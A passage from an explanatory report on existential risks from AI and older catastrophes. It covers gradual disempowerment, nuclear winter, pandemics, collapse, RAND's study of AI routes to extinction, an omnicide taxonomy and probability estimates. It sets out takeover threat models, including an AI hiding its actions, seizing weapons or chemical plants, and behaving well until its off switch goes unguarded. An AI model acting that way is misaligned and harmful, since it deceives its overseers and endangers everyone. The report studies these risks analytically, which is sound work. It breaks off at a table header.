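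Going back would also become harder. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and then nobody can step in when the system fails. A factory could probably retrain a few hammer makers in months, but a country whose engineers had not run its electricity grid for twenty years would have much more trouble running it again.

### A state that lives on data centres

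Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on workers' wages and spending and $20 billion from taxes on data centres. AI then takes over most work and the economy grows. Revenue doubles to $200 billion, but workers now provide only $10 billion of it and data centres $190 billion.

| Event | Annual revenue lost before | Annual revenue lost after |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of workers stop working | $8 billion (8%) | $1 billion (0.5%) |
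| The owners of a tenth of the data centres move them abroad | $2 billion (2%) | $19 billion (9.5%) |

This government could afford to be more generous than before, but it would lose much less by ignoring its citizens and much more by annoying the companies. Spending on schools used to raise tax revenue by helping workers earn more, but a power line to a new data centre would now bring in more.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, told CBS News that oil states are usually authoritarian because their rulers can raise money and stay in power without most citizens' taxes or votes. He expects states that rely on AI for their economies and armies to become less democratic in a similar way.

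Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in the late 1960s and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway still needed its citizens to drill the oil, staff the ministries and serve in the army. In the state Kulveit describes, machines would do most of that work too, so a ruler who cancelled an election would no longer need thousands of soldiers and police officers to cooperate.

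People could also lose influence over decisions while elections continued. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, modelled this with the mathematician Alvin Moon and explained the results in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. An organisation can automate people out of a decision or add AI systems to the group that makes it. Boudreaux thought a third route, "agenda control", was the most subtle. The AI has no vote but selects the options people see. For example, a minister choosing among three plans may never learn that the AI left out a fourth.

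### Culture, and how one loss leads to another

Songs, beliefs and customs have survived only if people chose to repeat them. This has given people some protection, because they might abandon a custom that made them miserable. If AI systems write most of what people read and provide much of their companionship, an idea could spread because it holds attention or suits whoever pays for the systems, even if it harms its audience.

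This is the vaguest part of the argument, since people have always produced harmful propaganda without AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Gradual disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims throughout, and mentioned the post's discussion of states that live on resource income as a part that had some.

People who lose one kind of influence can usually make up for it with another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that taxes their former employers, and citizens with a bad government can strike or publish complaints. Gradual disempowerment would weaken all these remedies at the same time. People without wages would have less money for campaigns and newspapers, while AI companies would have more money to persuade voters that they would lose their benefits if AI were restricted. A government that depended on those companies for revenue would be inclined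 to relax the rules on automation, and more people would then lose their wages.

### From disempowerment to extinction

If people could never reverse these losses, humanity would be disempowered, even if everyone was comfortable. The OpenAI employee compared people in this position to passengers in a very nice car who can't control where it goes.

Extinction would require several more steps. The machine economy would have to need the land, water or energy that people depend on. People would have to lose the money, legal rights and physical force that might let them keep enough for themselves. The AI systems, or the few people they still obeyed, would also have to care too little about everyone else to leave them a share.

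The first of these could follow from growth alone. A robot economy that kept doubling every year would, within about 14 years, need all the sunlight that crops depend on, and people could starve without anyone attacking them. The other two steps are separate assumptions, so extinction by this route is less likely than disempowerment.

A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* called gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself, arguing that humanity's potential would technically survive even if a billionaire with obedient AI systems killed almost everyone else. Another commenter found this disgusting. They disagreed mainly about what counts as existential, which doesn't change how many people would die in that scenario.

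### Shares, votes and honest advisers

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people would stop earning wages but finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. People without wages could still own shares in the companies that own the machines, and governments could tax AI and hand out the money.

Duvenaud answers, in a passage Wilbin quotes on the EA Forum, that owning everything at the start did not protect earlier elites. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings also lost their absolute power and became figureheads.

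The comparison is better evidence that people would lose power than that they would lose their livelihoods, since many aristocrats stayed rich and the king kept his palaces. Suppose people's investments make up half the economy and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the other half, in which they hold no shares, doubles every year. After ten years people would be 2.6 times as rich but would own only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the economy. A fund that bought into every new company would prevent this, though it might be hard to run when new industries appeared every few months. Many people own almost nothing, so they would depend on government redistribution.

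Voters could demand that. But Duvenaud worries that if people's only income were a payment from the state, they could get ahead only by pressing the government for more, and many would feel forced to become full-time activists. They would not be disempowered as long as the government had to listen to them. Whether it had to would depend on what happens to a government that ignores an election, and automated police and soldiers would make ignoring one much safer for the government.

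Another defence relies on AI itself. People would want their AI advisers to be honest, and an honest adviser could read every bill put to parliament, argue for their interests and warn them if they were losing influence. If some organisations stopped serving their owners or the public, courts and voters could correct them.

This would help a great deal if the main problem were that people failed to notice what was happening, but it would help the hammer maker much less. An honest adviser could tell her that automation was weakening everyone's position, but would also have to say that keeping her staff would bankrupt the company. She would need an agreement that bound her competitors. AI advisers might help to negotiate one, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

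### Whether competition leaves a choice

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that people will become unnecessary so quickly. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks lie between a more capable AI and its effects on the economy, so the changes will take decades and people will have much collective influence over them. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he added that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He acknowledged that a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, could undermine his framework.

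A slower transition would give people more time to pass laws, but companies would still face competitive pressure to replace people with AI, so gradual disempowerment could still happen, even if it took decades.

Competition is weaker where people want a human to do the job, as they may with a nurse or a judge, and where everyone has to follow the same rule. If the law made every hammer factory keep human inspectors, no domestic factory could undercut the others by dismissing its own. Mitchell calls such deliberate steps "strategic friction". Foreign factories could still sell hammers for less, so the government might need tariffs or a treaty. Armies would be harder to restrain, because a country that waited for human decisions could lose a battle to one that didn't.

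The economist Dani Rodrik argues in *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, published in Social Europe, that technology firms, employers, professions and governments can still choose what role AI plays. He also thinks the immediate benefits are so tempting that people will need to commit themselves to limits.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and his co-authors include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Expecting very powerful AI could likewise cause a social upheaval before the AI exists.

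Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but thought this might not happen, because those who resisted the pressure to automate would lose out to those who gave in. They thought that stopping the process might be harder than preventing AI systems from pursuing openly harmful goals. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a conflict over AI, but not to expect that people would win it. A serious conflict could also do great damage.

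### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Voters have already shown some of the opposition that Jedlička expected. In November 2026, Georgia elected Keisha Lance Bottoms as governor after she pledged to pause new data centre projects, and Texas elected Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium, according to Be Giant's *How data centres became a sleeper issue in the U.S. midterms*. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, the technology critic Paris Marx said in Imprint's *Tech critic Paris Marx discusses hyperscale data centres in UW talk* (2026).

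These results are strong evidence that people can still use elections against the AI industry. They are much weaker evidence that people could do so in a state that no longer needs them, because Georgia and Texas still depend on their residents' work and spending. Other rich democracies also get most of their revenue from taxes on wages and purchases, so the shift in the worked example has hardly begun.

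Evidence about delegation is patchier. Marx cited an MIT report that found 95 per cent of companies' trials of generative AI were producing no return, and said a Canadian tax agency's chatbot had given wrong advice two-thirds of the time. Both findings fit Narayanan's view that adoption is slow, but they concern particular products at an early stage, and AI has improved quickly.

Rodrik's own experience suggests otherwise. He asked a chatbot for options that the American president's economic advisers could present during a shortage of home care aides. It wrote a memo proposing and costing federal grants, changes to Medicaid pay and a visa programme, and added a political strategy he had not requested. An adviser who took the memo straight to the president would have let the AI set the agenda. But this was one informal test, and Rodrik was free to ignore the answer.

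Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate alone would be hard to interpret, because it could fall if the advice improved or if people stopped checking it. An employer could tell the difference by planting known mistakes in the advice and counting how many the staff caught.

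## Nuclear winter, pandemics and social collapse

Gradual disempowerment has hardly begun, so most evidence about it is indirect. There is a longer record of the disasters behind older fears. Plagues have killed large shares of the people on some continents, many states have collapsed, and two cities burned after nuclear attacks in 1945. People survived all of these disasters, which helps to show how hard it would be to kill everyone and how much damage a society can recover from.

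The record of past disasters can't show that extinction is impossible, because nobody would be here to study a disaster that had killed everyone. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on the subject, some past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened now, and people have since created new threats.

### Soot, cold and hunger

Nuclear explosions over cities would start enormous fires, and the smoke would contain soot, dark particles of carbon. Rain usually washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within a few weeks, but if the fires carried it into the stratosphere, above the rain, it could stay there for years. Sunlight would warm the soot and the air around it, lifting it higher. Less light would reach the ground, so the surface would cool and less rain would fall. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* attributes nuclear winter to radioactive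 fallout, but fallout is a separate danger and would not block the sun.

The astronomer Carl Sagan helped to make the idea of nuclear winter famous in the 1980s. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for The American Conservative recalls hearing then that everyone would die fighting over the last carrot, and cites a lifetime of such warnings as a reason to be sceptical about AI. But no war has tested the theory. Countries have avoided nuclear war, so the absence of a nuclear winter doesn't show that such a war would be harmless.

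Crops are especially vulnerable because a late frost, or a growing season a few weeks shorter, can ruin a harvest. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and co-authors simulated wars that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The smallest amount represented a limited war between India and Pakistan, and the largest a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. For each war, they estimated how much food farms and fisheries would still produce and compared it with what people need. In the simulations, anything above the smallest amount of soot caused mass food shortages in almost every country. After the largest war, famine could kill billions of people, far more than the explosions would.

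Government decisions would also affect how many people starved. If harvests fell by 40 per cent and the world had four months' food in store, the stores would cover the shortfall for ten months. After that, farms could feed only 60 per cent of the population its usual diet. People could stretch the supply by eating grain now fed to animals, but countries with food to spare might refuse to export it.

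Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. That amount is the weight of material that burns, multiplied by the share that turns into soot and the share of that soot that rises high enough. If each of these is half what a researcher assumes, the total is an eighth, and 150 million tonnes becomes about 19 million. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires in detail and found that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot into the stratosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the simulated area contained too little flammable material.

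Real fires give some support to both sides. In 1991 smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed mostly in the lower atmosphere and had little effect on the world's climate, although Sagan had feared much worse. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia around the start of 2020 did reach the stratosphere, and it rose further as the sun warmed it. The US National Academies reviewed the whole chain of effects in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found large uncertainties and called for more research.

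Some people would probably survive even if a nuclear war produced as much soot as the higher estimates suggest. All nine nuclear-armed states are in the northern hemisphere, and southern food exporters such as Australia and New Zealand might still be able to feed their own people. The American research institute RAND (2024) assessed nuclear war, severe pandemics and four other threats for the US Department of Homeland Security. It judged that nuclear war could lead to nuclear winter but was unlikely to pose a risk of extinction.

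### Why plagues leave survivors

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years from 1347. Crops rotted in the fields, and surviving labourers could demand higher wages. Yet kingdoms, churches and universities carried on, and the population eventually recovered.

The peoples of the Americas fared worse after 1492. By some estimates, new diseases combined with war, forced labour and hunger killed nine-tenths of them in little more than a century. Many of their descendants then lived under foreign rule, so for these societies the outcome was closer to disempowerment than to extinction.

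An epidemic tends to slow itself down. Suppose each infected person at first infects three others, so that the replacement number, R, is three. Once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease and have either died or become immune, each new case infects only one other person on average. After that the epidemic shrinks. In the standard model, where people mix at random, it misses about 6 per cent of the population altogether. In a world of 8.2 billion that is nearly 500 million people, even if the disease kills everyone who catches it. (The calculation assumes that people meet fewer others as the population thins out.)

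Real people don't mix at random. Some live on remote islands, and many would stay at home once they saw their neighbours dying. People also differ genetically, so a germ seldom kills everyone it infects. A germ also dies out if it kills its hosts before they can infect anyone else.

These protections fail if a germ can survive without the species it is killing. A skin fungus has driven dozens of frog species to extinction, partly because it survives in other frogs that tolerate it. Biologists worry that mirror bacteria might similarly persist in soil and water, however few people were left.

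An engineered disease might escape some of the natural limits, because its makers could choose features that evolution does not favour. Making one would still be hard. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared it to building with Lego without the instructions. If one piece is out of place, he said, the whole thing collapses; otherwise, designing drugs would be very easy. His argument implies that any single attempt would probably fail, but someone is more likely to succeed if many people try over many years with better tools.

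### Two explanations of collapse

A society can also collapse without a war or plague large enough to explain it. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, canals and laws, all of which cost money. Early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less.

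Suppose each of a kingdom's canals takes ten cartloads of grain a year to maintain. The first adds a hundred cartloads to the harvest, but the sixth adds only eight, so it makes the kingdom poorer. If most of what the state maintains uses more than it produces, people may be better off without the state, and a shock that the kingdom would once have survived can bring it down. Tainter's best-known example is Rome. Conquest paid for itself at first, but later emperors had to support armies and officials out of yearly taxes. They debased the coinage and taxed farmers so heavily that many had little reason to defend the empire.

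Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, puts more of the blame on rulers. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest through violence and control of resources. The rulers take more and more and fight one another for it, which leaves the society poorer, more corrupt and more likely to collapse after a drought or an invasion. Kemp argues that ordinary people often benefited from collapse because they no longer had to pay tax or tribute.

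Tainter's theory implies that a society needs to solve its problems with fewer resources, or find a new source of energy to sustain its current solutions, whereas Kemp wants people to share wealth and power more equally. It is hard to tell from history which theory is right, because large, complicated states have usually been unequal as well.

Under either theory, past collapses did not end civilisation. When one state fell, others survived nearby, and most of its people already knew how to grow food. Both men think a modern collapse would be different. Tainter argued that neighbours would now absorb or prop up a single failing country, so the next collapse would have to be global. Kemp points out that most people now depend on specialists for food and water, and that a failing government might have nuclear weapons.

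### How many people would be left

Death rates that sound almost total can leave a great many survivors. The table starts from a world population of 8.2 billion. Growth of 1 per cent a year is fast by historical standards, while 0.1 per cent is closer to the rate before industrialisation.

| Share killed | Survivors | Years to recover at 1% a year | Years to recover at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
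| 90% | 820 million | 230 | 2,300 |
| 99% | 82 million | 460 | 4,600 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 930 | 9,200 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 1,390 | 13,800 |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, estimates that the species would need at least a few thousand survivors to recover. By that estimate, even the outcome in the last row of the table is not extinction.

Where the survivors live matters as much as their number. If 99.99 per cent of people died in every place, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors, and nine in ten villages of a thousand people would have none. Many survivors would be alone and would have to find one another before they could raise children or farm together. If the 820,000 survivors were instead in remote communities that the disaster had not reached, they would still have their families, tools and fields.

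### Whether survivors could rebuild

Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers and engineers lacked. They would have seeds and livestock bred over thousands of years, and library books on how diseases spread and how to make electricity. They could take steel, copper and aluminium from empty buildings instead of mining ore. If a disaster killed 99 per cent of people, each survivor would have a hundred people's share of whatever had not burned or rotted.

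Bostrom's worry about depleted mines therefore applies more to fuel than to metal, because people can reuse scrap metal but not burned coal. A population of 82 million would need far less fuel than today's, and plenty of coal remains, though much of it is too deep to mine without machinery. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and old dams might supply electricity. Survivors could probably use these to restart some industry, but nobody has shown that they could build a full industrial economy that way.

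Skills may be harder to replace than fuel. A book can explain how to make a bearing or perform an operation, but people learn much of the work from others who already do it. Greece lost writing for about four centuries after its palace societies collapsed around 1200 BC. Small populations also can't support many specialists. Even if a few of the 820,000 survivors knew how to make computer chips, the group could not staff all the mines, chemical plants and factories that the work requires.

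A slow recovery would also leave people exposed to further disasters while they were few. Suppose each century brought a 5 per cent chance of a second disaster that killed all the survivors. A population that needed 460 years to recover would have a 79 per cent chance of lasting that long, compared with about 9 per cent for one that needed 4,600 years. The real risk would presumably fall as people multiplied and spread, but a damaged climate or leftover weapons could raise it.

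On this evidence, the population is more likely to recover than industry. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost it could probably invent it again. Industrialisation began only once and then spread, so we can be much less confident that it would happen again.

### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

An AI might deliberately cause one of these disasters and then pursue the survivors. Vermeer led a RAND study of this possibility in 2025 and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might succeed by exploiting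 nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate, without considering whether it would try.

Some people would probably survive a nuclear war and the nuclear winter after it, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the warheads could not contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would make less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

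The researchers did find disease a plausible route to extinction. The main obstacle was that the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening. Gulf News reported that in RAND's scenario for such an attack, people rather than an autonomous AI oversaw it and carried it out.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, even to the poles, but a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet might leave no survivors. Some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and the researchers thought enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise industrial-scale production of these gases while evading international monitoring.

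Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of these:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to continue after society collapsed

The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet today, because AI systems still depend on people. An AI that met it would already have the robot economy described in *AI 2027*. The second also looks difficult for now. According to Gulf News, RAND found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND also found that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or an AI gained unauthorised access.

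Vermeer's conclusion is less comforting than his starting hypothesis. He wrote that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to, and that it was "not absurd" to think AI might one day kill everyone. He still opposed shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He preferred to reduce the number of warheads, restrict the dangerous gases, watch for new diseases and fund safety research, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever attacked anyone.

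### Control first, extinction later

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objected to RAND's study on the grounds that a superintelligence would not have to kill everyone at once. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI would likewise need only enough force to make resistance hopeless. Once in control, it could kill the survivors by any means and over any length of time. The group also asked why an advanced AI should limit itself to the three methods RAND examined.

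This is a good objection to counting only the people who would die in the first attack. A community that could survive an epidemic by isolating itself for two years might not escape an opponent that hunted for it for a century. But the Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because Germany had an army ready to occupy the country, and the Netherlands was free again five years later because other nations had kept fighting. An AI would need to make every country submit and then prevent revolt indefinitely.

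The group also overstated RAND's scepticism. It wrote that the researchers had found all three routes highly unlikely, but Vermeer called disease a plausible one. One reader commented that the reply had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone, not ways of gaining control. The two positions are compatible, because an AI that had already taken over would probably have at least three of the four abilities on RAND's list, and only the goal of extinction would remain in doubt.

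Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. The Existential Risk Observatory conceded that calculation would do little to prove or disprove its scenario. RAND's approach better meets this standard, because someone could show that one of its four requirements was unnecessary or that an existing system met one.

### Who might intend the killing

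RAND assumed an AI that wanted everyone dead, but people could also use AI to kill one another. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sorted the possibilities by who intends the deaths. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and illustrate each category with a fictional story.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
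|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over work and politics, and replace farmland with solar panels until most people starve |
| States | Automated defences answer each border violation with a larger attack until the war is global |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one resorts to a biological weapon |
| Individuals | Small groups that want humanity to end plan an attack with the help of AI |
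| An AI | It wins a war with the help of human allies, keeps the survivors content, and kills them once machines can run the economy |

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if the intent was narrower, as when a government means to destroy one enemy and almost everybody dies. The law treats a murderer who also kills bystanders in much the same way. If a scenario fits several categories, they assign it to the first one it matches. The five categories cover every case by construction, so the scheme is not evidence that any of the scenarios will happen.

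The stories about states, companies and individuals show that obedient AI would not be enough to prevent omnicide. In them, people supply the intention and the machines mostly do what they were built to do. Solving alignment would have prevented only some of the endings described. The story about states resembles the old fear of accidental nuclear war, with drones in place of missiles.

Omnicide is broader than extinction because it includes killing "almost all" humans, which could leave a population able to recover. In the story about states, the war kills almost everyone, but hundreds of thousands of people might still be alive in places where nobody was fighting. In the story about an AI, the war kills a large part of humanity, and the machines kill everyone else later, when they no longer need people and start using living things as material and fuel. The Existential Risk Observatory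 described this sequence, which meets RAND's fourth requirement before the last people die.

The first story is harder to reconcile with RAND's study. Vermeer wrote that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team looked only at weapons, disease and the climate. In this story nobody is trying to kill anyone. People lose their income, their votes and finally their farmland, much as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described. The story still depends on governments giving robots legal rights and voters losing every chance to stop the process, all within a few years of 2027.

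Critch is an AI researcher, and Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto who won a Fields Medal in 2026. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the two now run the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which was founded on the premise that nobody rigorously understands what it would mean for AI to be safe. Their standing is a reason to read the stories carefully, but skill in mathematics does not imply good judgement about how wars start.

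### Whether any realistic path exists

In September 2026 MIT Technology Review's AI journalists disagreed, in answers to readers, about whether AI would destroy humanity. The magazine's Japanese edition published the answers as *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026). Grace Huckins thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone, but she had noticed that pessimists' forecasts of AI's abilities, and of how hard it would be to align, had been uncomfortably accurate in recent years. She thought this meant people should take the pessimists' worst predictions seriously, not that those predictions would come true.

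A second answer was a firm no. According to this answer, AI might kill some people, for instance through an attack on essential services, a new disease or an economic collapse that led to war and famine, but the death of everyone belongs to apocalyptic science fiction. Business Today summarised the argument as saying that there is no realistic pathway from AI's current capabilities to killing everyone.

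That is consistent with RAND's findings, since no existing system has all four abilities on the list. Huckins is concerned about what later systems might do. The pessimists' good forecasting record is better evidence that AI will keep gaining abilities than that it will gain these four, because nobody has yet been able to test a forecast about an AI that could manage without people.

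## The endings compared: mechanism, order and probability

People have experienced plagues, wars and collapses, but not superintelligence, grey goo or mirror bacteria. Arguments about these newer dangers depend on how each would grow and what would stop it, so the table compares all the cases on those points.

| Ending | What starts it | Doubling time | Limiting resource | Does it adapt to defences? | Who is left to recover |
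|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey goo | Someone releases a machine that copies itself out of living matter | About 100 seconds at the fastest | Living matter, with waste heat limiting the speed | Only by design or through lucky copying errors | Nobody, if it consumes the biosphere |
| Mirror bacteria | A laboratory builds one and it escapes | Unknown, perhaps hours | Nutrients without handedness | Yes, by evolving | Perhaps scattered survivors, living among the bacteria |
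| Self-copying AI programs | A person's instruction or an agent's own plan | 54 minutes in one demonstration | Computers with suitable processors | Partly, by finding new weaknesses | Nearly everyone, if the programs only copy themselves |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Training produces a goal its makers did not intend | None needed | Electricity and chips, until it can replace human workers | Yes, by planning | Nobody, or people who live by its permission |
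| *AI 2027* | AI automates AI research, then robots build robots | Seven to eight months for the robots | Chips and factories at first, energy later | Yes, by planning | Nobody in one ending, nearly everyone in the other |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition to replace people with AI | None | No single resource, though laws and customers can slow it | Yes, if AI companies get the laws weakened | Everyone, but without control |
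| Nuclear winter | Nuclear war | None | Material that burns and makes soot | No | Probably many people, mostly in the south |
| Pandemic | A natural or engineered germ | Days to weeks at first | People who can still catch it | Yes, by evolving | People who escape it or recover |
| Social collapse | Rising costs or inequality, then a shock | None | Does not apply | No | Most people |

### Fixed limits and an opponent that plans

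Grey goo and germs have no foresight. A shortage of sulphur would slow Freitas's machines, and defenders who knew about the shortage could rely on it to do so. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but only after it has killed most of them and a few have happened to survive.

People fear a superintelligence because it could anticipate obstacles. It could redesign its machines to need less sulphur, or behave well until nobody was guarding the off switch. It could also study a defence in advance and wait until the defence was weakest.

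However well it plans, a superintelligence is constrained by heat and chemistry as much as bacteria are, and it needs people until it has robots. Freitas could estimate the speed of grey goo from a few physical quantities, but there is no comparable calculation for a superintelligence because, as Russell argued, nobody can list its methods in advance.

### Which danger comes first

Humanity can go extinct only once, so an earlier danger reduces the chance that a later one will be the cause. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in the 2030s, and a 10 per cent chance that mirror bacteria would do so in the 2040s if anyone were still alive. The bacteria then add only 7 percentage points, and the total is 37 per cent rather than 40. One danger can also raise or lower the risk from another. Capable AI might help somebody build a mirror bacterium sooner, as Amodei has argued,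 or help others detect it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk accumulates the longer people remain in a dangerous condition. An asteroid could strike in any year, so doubling the period of exposure roughly doubles the risk. A step risk comes from a one-time transition, such as building the first superintelligence. It depends mostly on how well people have prepared, and taking longer over the transition doesn't by itself make it more dangerous.

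Bostrom argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them from dangerous nanomachines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence safe. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the risks of both.

Suppose nanotechnology carries a one-off risk of 5 per cent and superintelligence one of 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 14.5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the nanotechnology risk, the total is 10 per cent.

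That conclusion, and therefore Bostrom's ordering, depends on how much people would learn from the first danger. If governments learned from surviving nanotechnology how to control dangerous research, and this halved the later risk from AI, the total risk would be 9.75 per cent, slightly less than with superintelligence first. So far AI has advanced much further than molecular manufacturing, which is the order Bostrom preferred, though not because of any deliberate policy.

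### When a delay is worth its cost

The same distinction gives a way to judge whether to postpone superintelligence. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that a superintelligence that went well would end them. The chance of getting through 50 years is 0.999^50, or about 95.1 per cent, so a 50-year delay carries about a 4.9 per cent chance of catastrophe from those dangers. The delay reduces overall risk if it cuts the one-off risk from superintelligence by more than roughly 4.9 percentage points.

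More exactly, if the one-off risk is s now and would be s′ after the delay, waiting improves the odds when

0.951 × (1 − s′) > 1 − s.

If the risk is 10 per cent now, the delay is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 5.4 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent now, lowering it to 47 per cent is enough. If it is only 3 per cent now, the delay is not worthwhile even if it makes superintelligence perfectly safe.

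The yearly risk matters just as much. At 0.01 per cent a year, the total risk over a 50-year delay is only 0.5 per cent, but at 1 per cent a year it is nearly 40 per cent. A shorter delay carries less risk. Over two years at 0.1 per cent a year, the total is 0.2 per cent, so on this calculation a short pause needs to achieve very little to be worthwhile.

A serious objection is that the delay may not make AI safer. If chips kept improving while AI research stood still, developers might resume with enough computing power to make AI advance in a sudden jump. The most careful companies might stop while careless ones carried on. Researchers also learn about alignment by studying advanced models, and a pause could leave them with only old ones.

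These are reasons to plan a pause carefully, and they matter less if governments can enforce it on everyone and also limit the chips. The security and oversight that Christiano wants companies to build could reduce the risk even if no new model appeared. But the whole decision depends on the size of that reduction, which the formula can't provide.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated s in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how the world works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. He split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

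| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
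| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final figure is about 5 per cent. By the definitions in this report, permanent disempowerment is always an existential catastrophe, which would make the last probability 100 per cent and the total 5.4 per cent. In a note added in 2022, Carlsmith said his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Modest revisions are enough to produce such a rise, since raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent.

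Yudkowsky calls one common mistake in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying many moderate probabilities always gives a small number, so almost anything can look unlikely if it is divided into enough stages. Twelve stages at 80 per cent each come to about 7 per cent. People also tend to forget how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had come true. In a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, 40 per cent might be too low for the next stage.

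Soares made this criticism of Carlsmith's report. He also argued elsewhere that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If survival depended on four independent conditions, each with a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of surviving would be only 24 per cent.

Carlsmith's method doesn't automatically commit the fallacy, because he made each premise's probability conditional on the earlier ones. Listing the premises also lets readers find exactly where they disagree, which a single number does not. But a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so multiplying the probabilities leaves out some of the risk. The people Carlsmith asked to review his report reached very different totals, with Thorstad's far below 1 per cent and Soares's above 75 per cent.

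### Estimates from 2008 to 2022

Most published estimates come from asking people directly for a number. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a questionnaire to participants at an Oxford conference on the subject. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave their own estimates in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), as Ord did in *The Precipice* (2020).

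In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on particular dangers debated superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the tournament. The table gives medians for the conference and the tournament.

| Date | Respondents | Question | AI | Nanotechnology | Engineered disease | Nuclear war |
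|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
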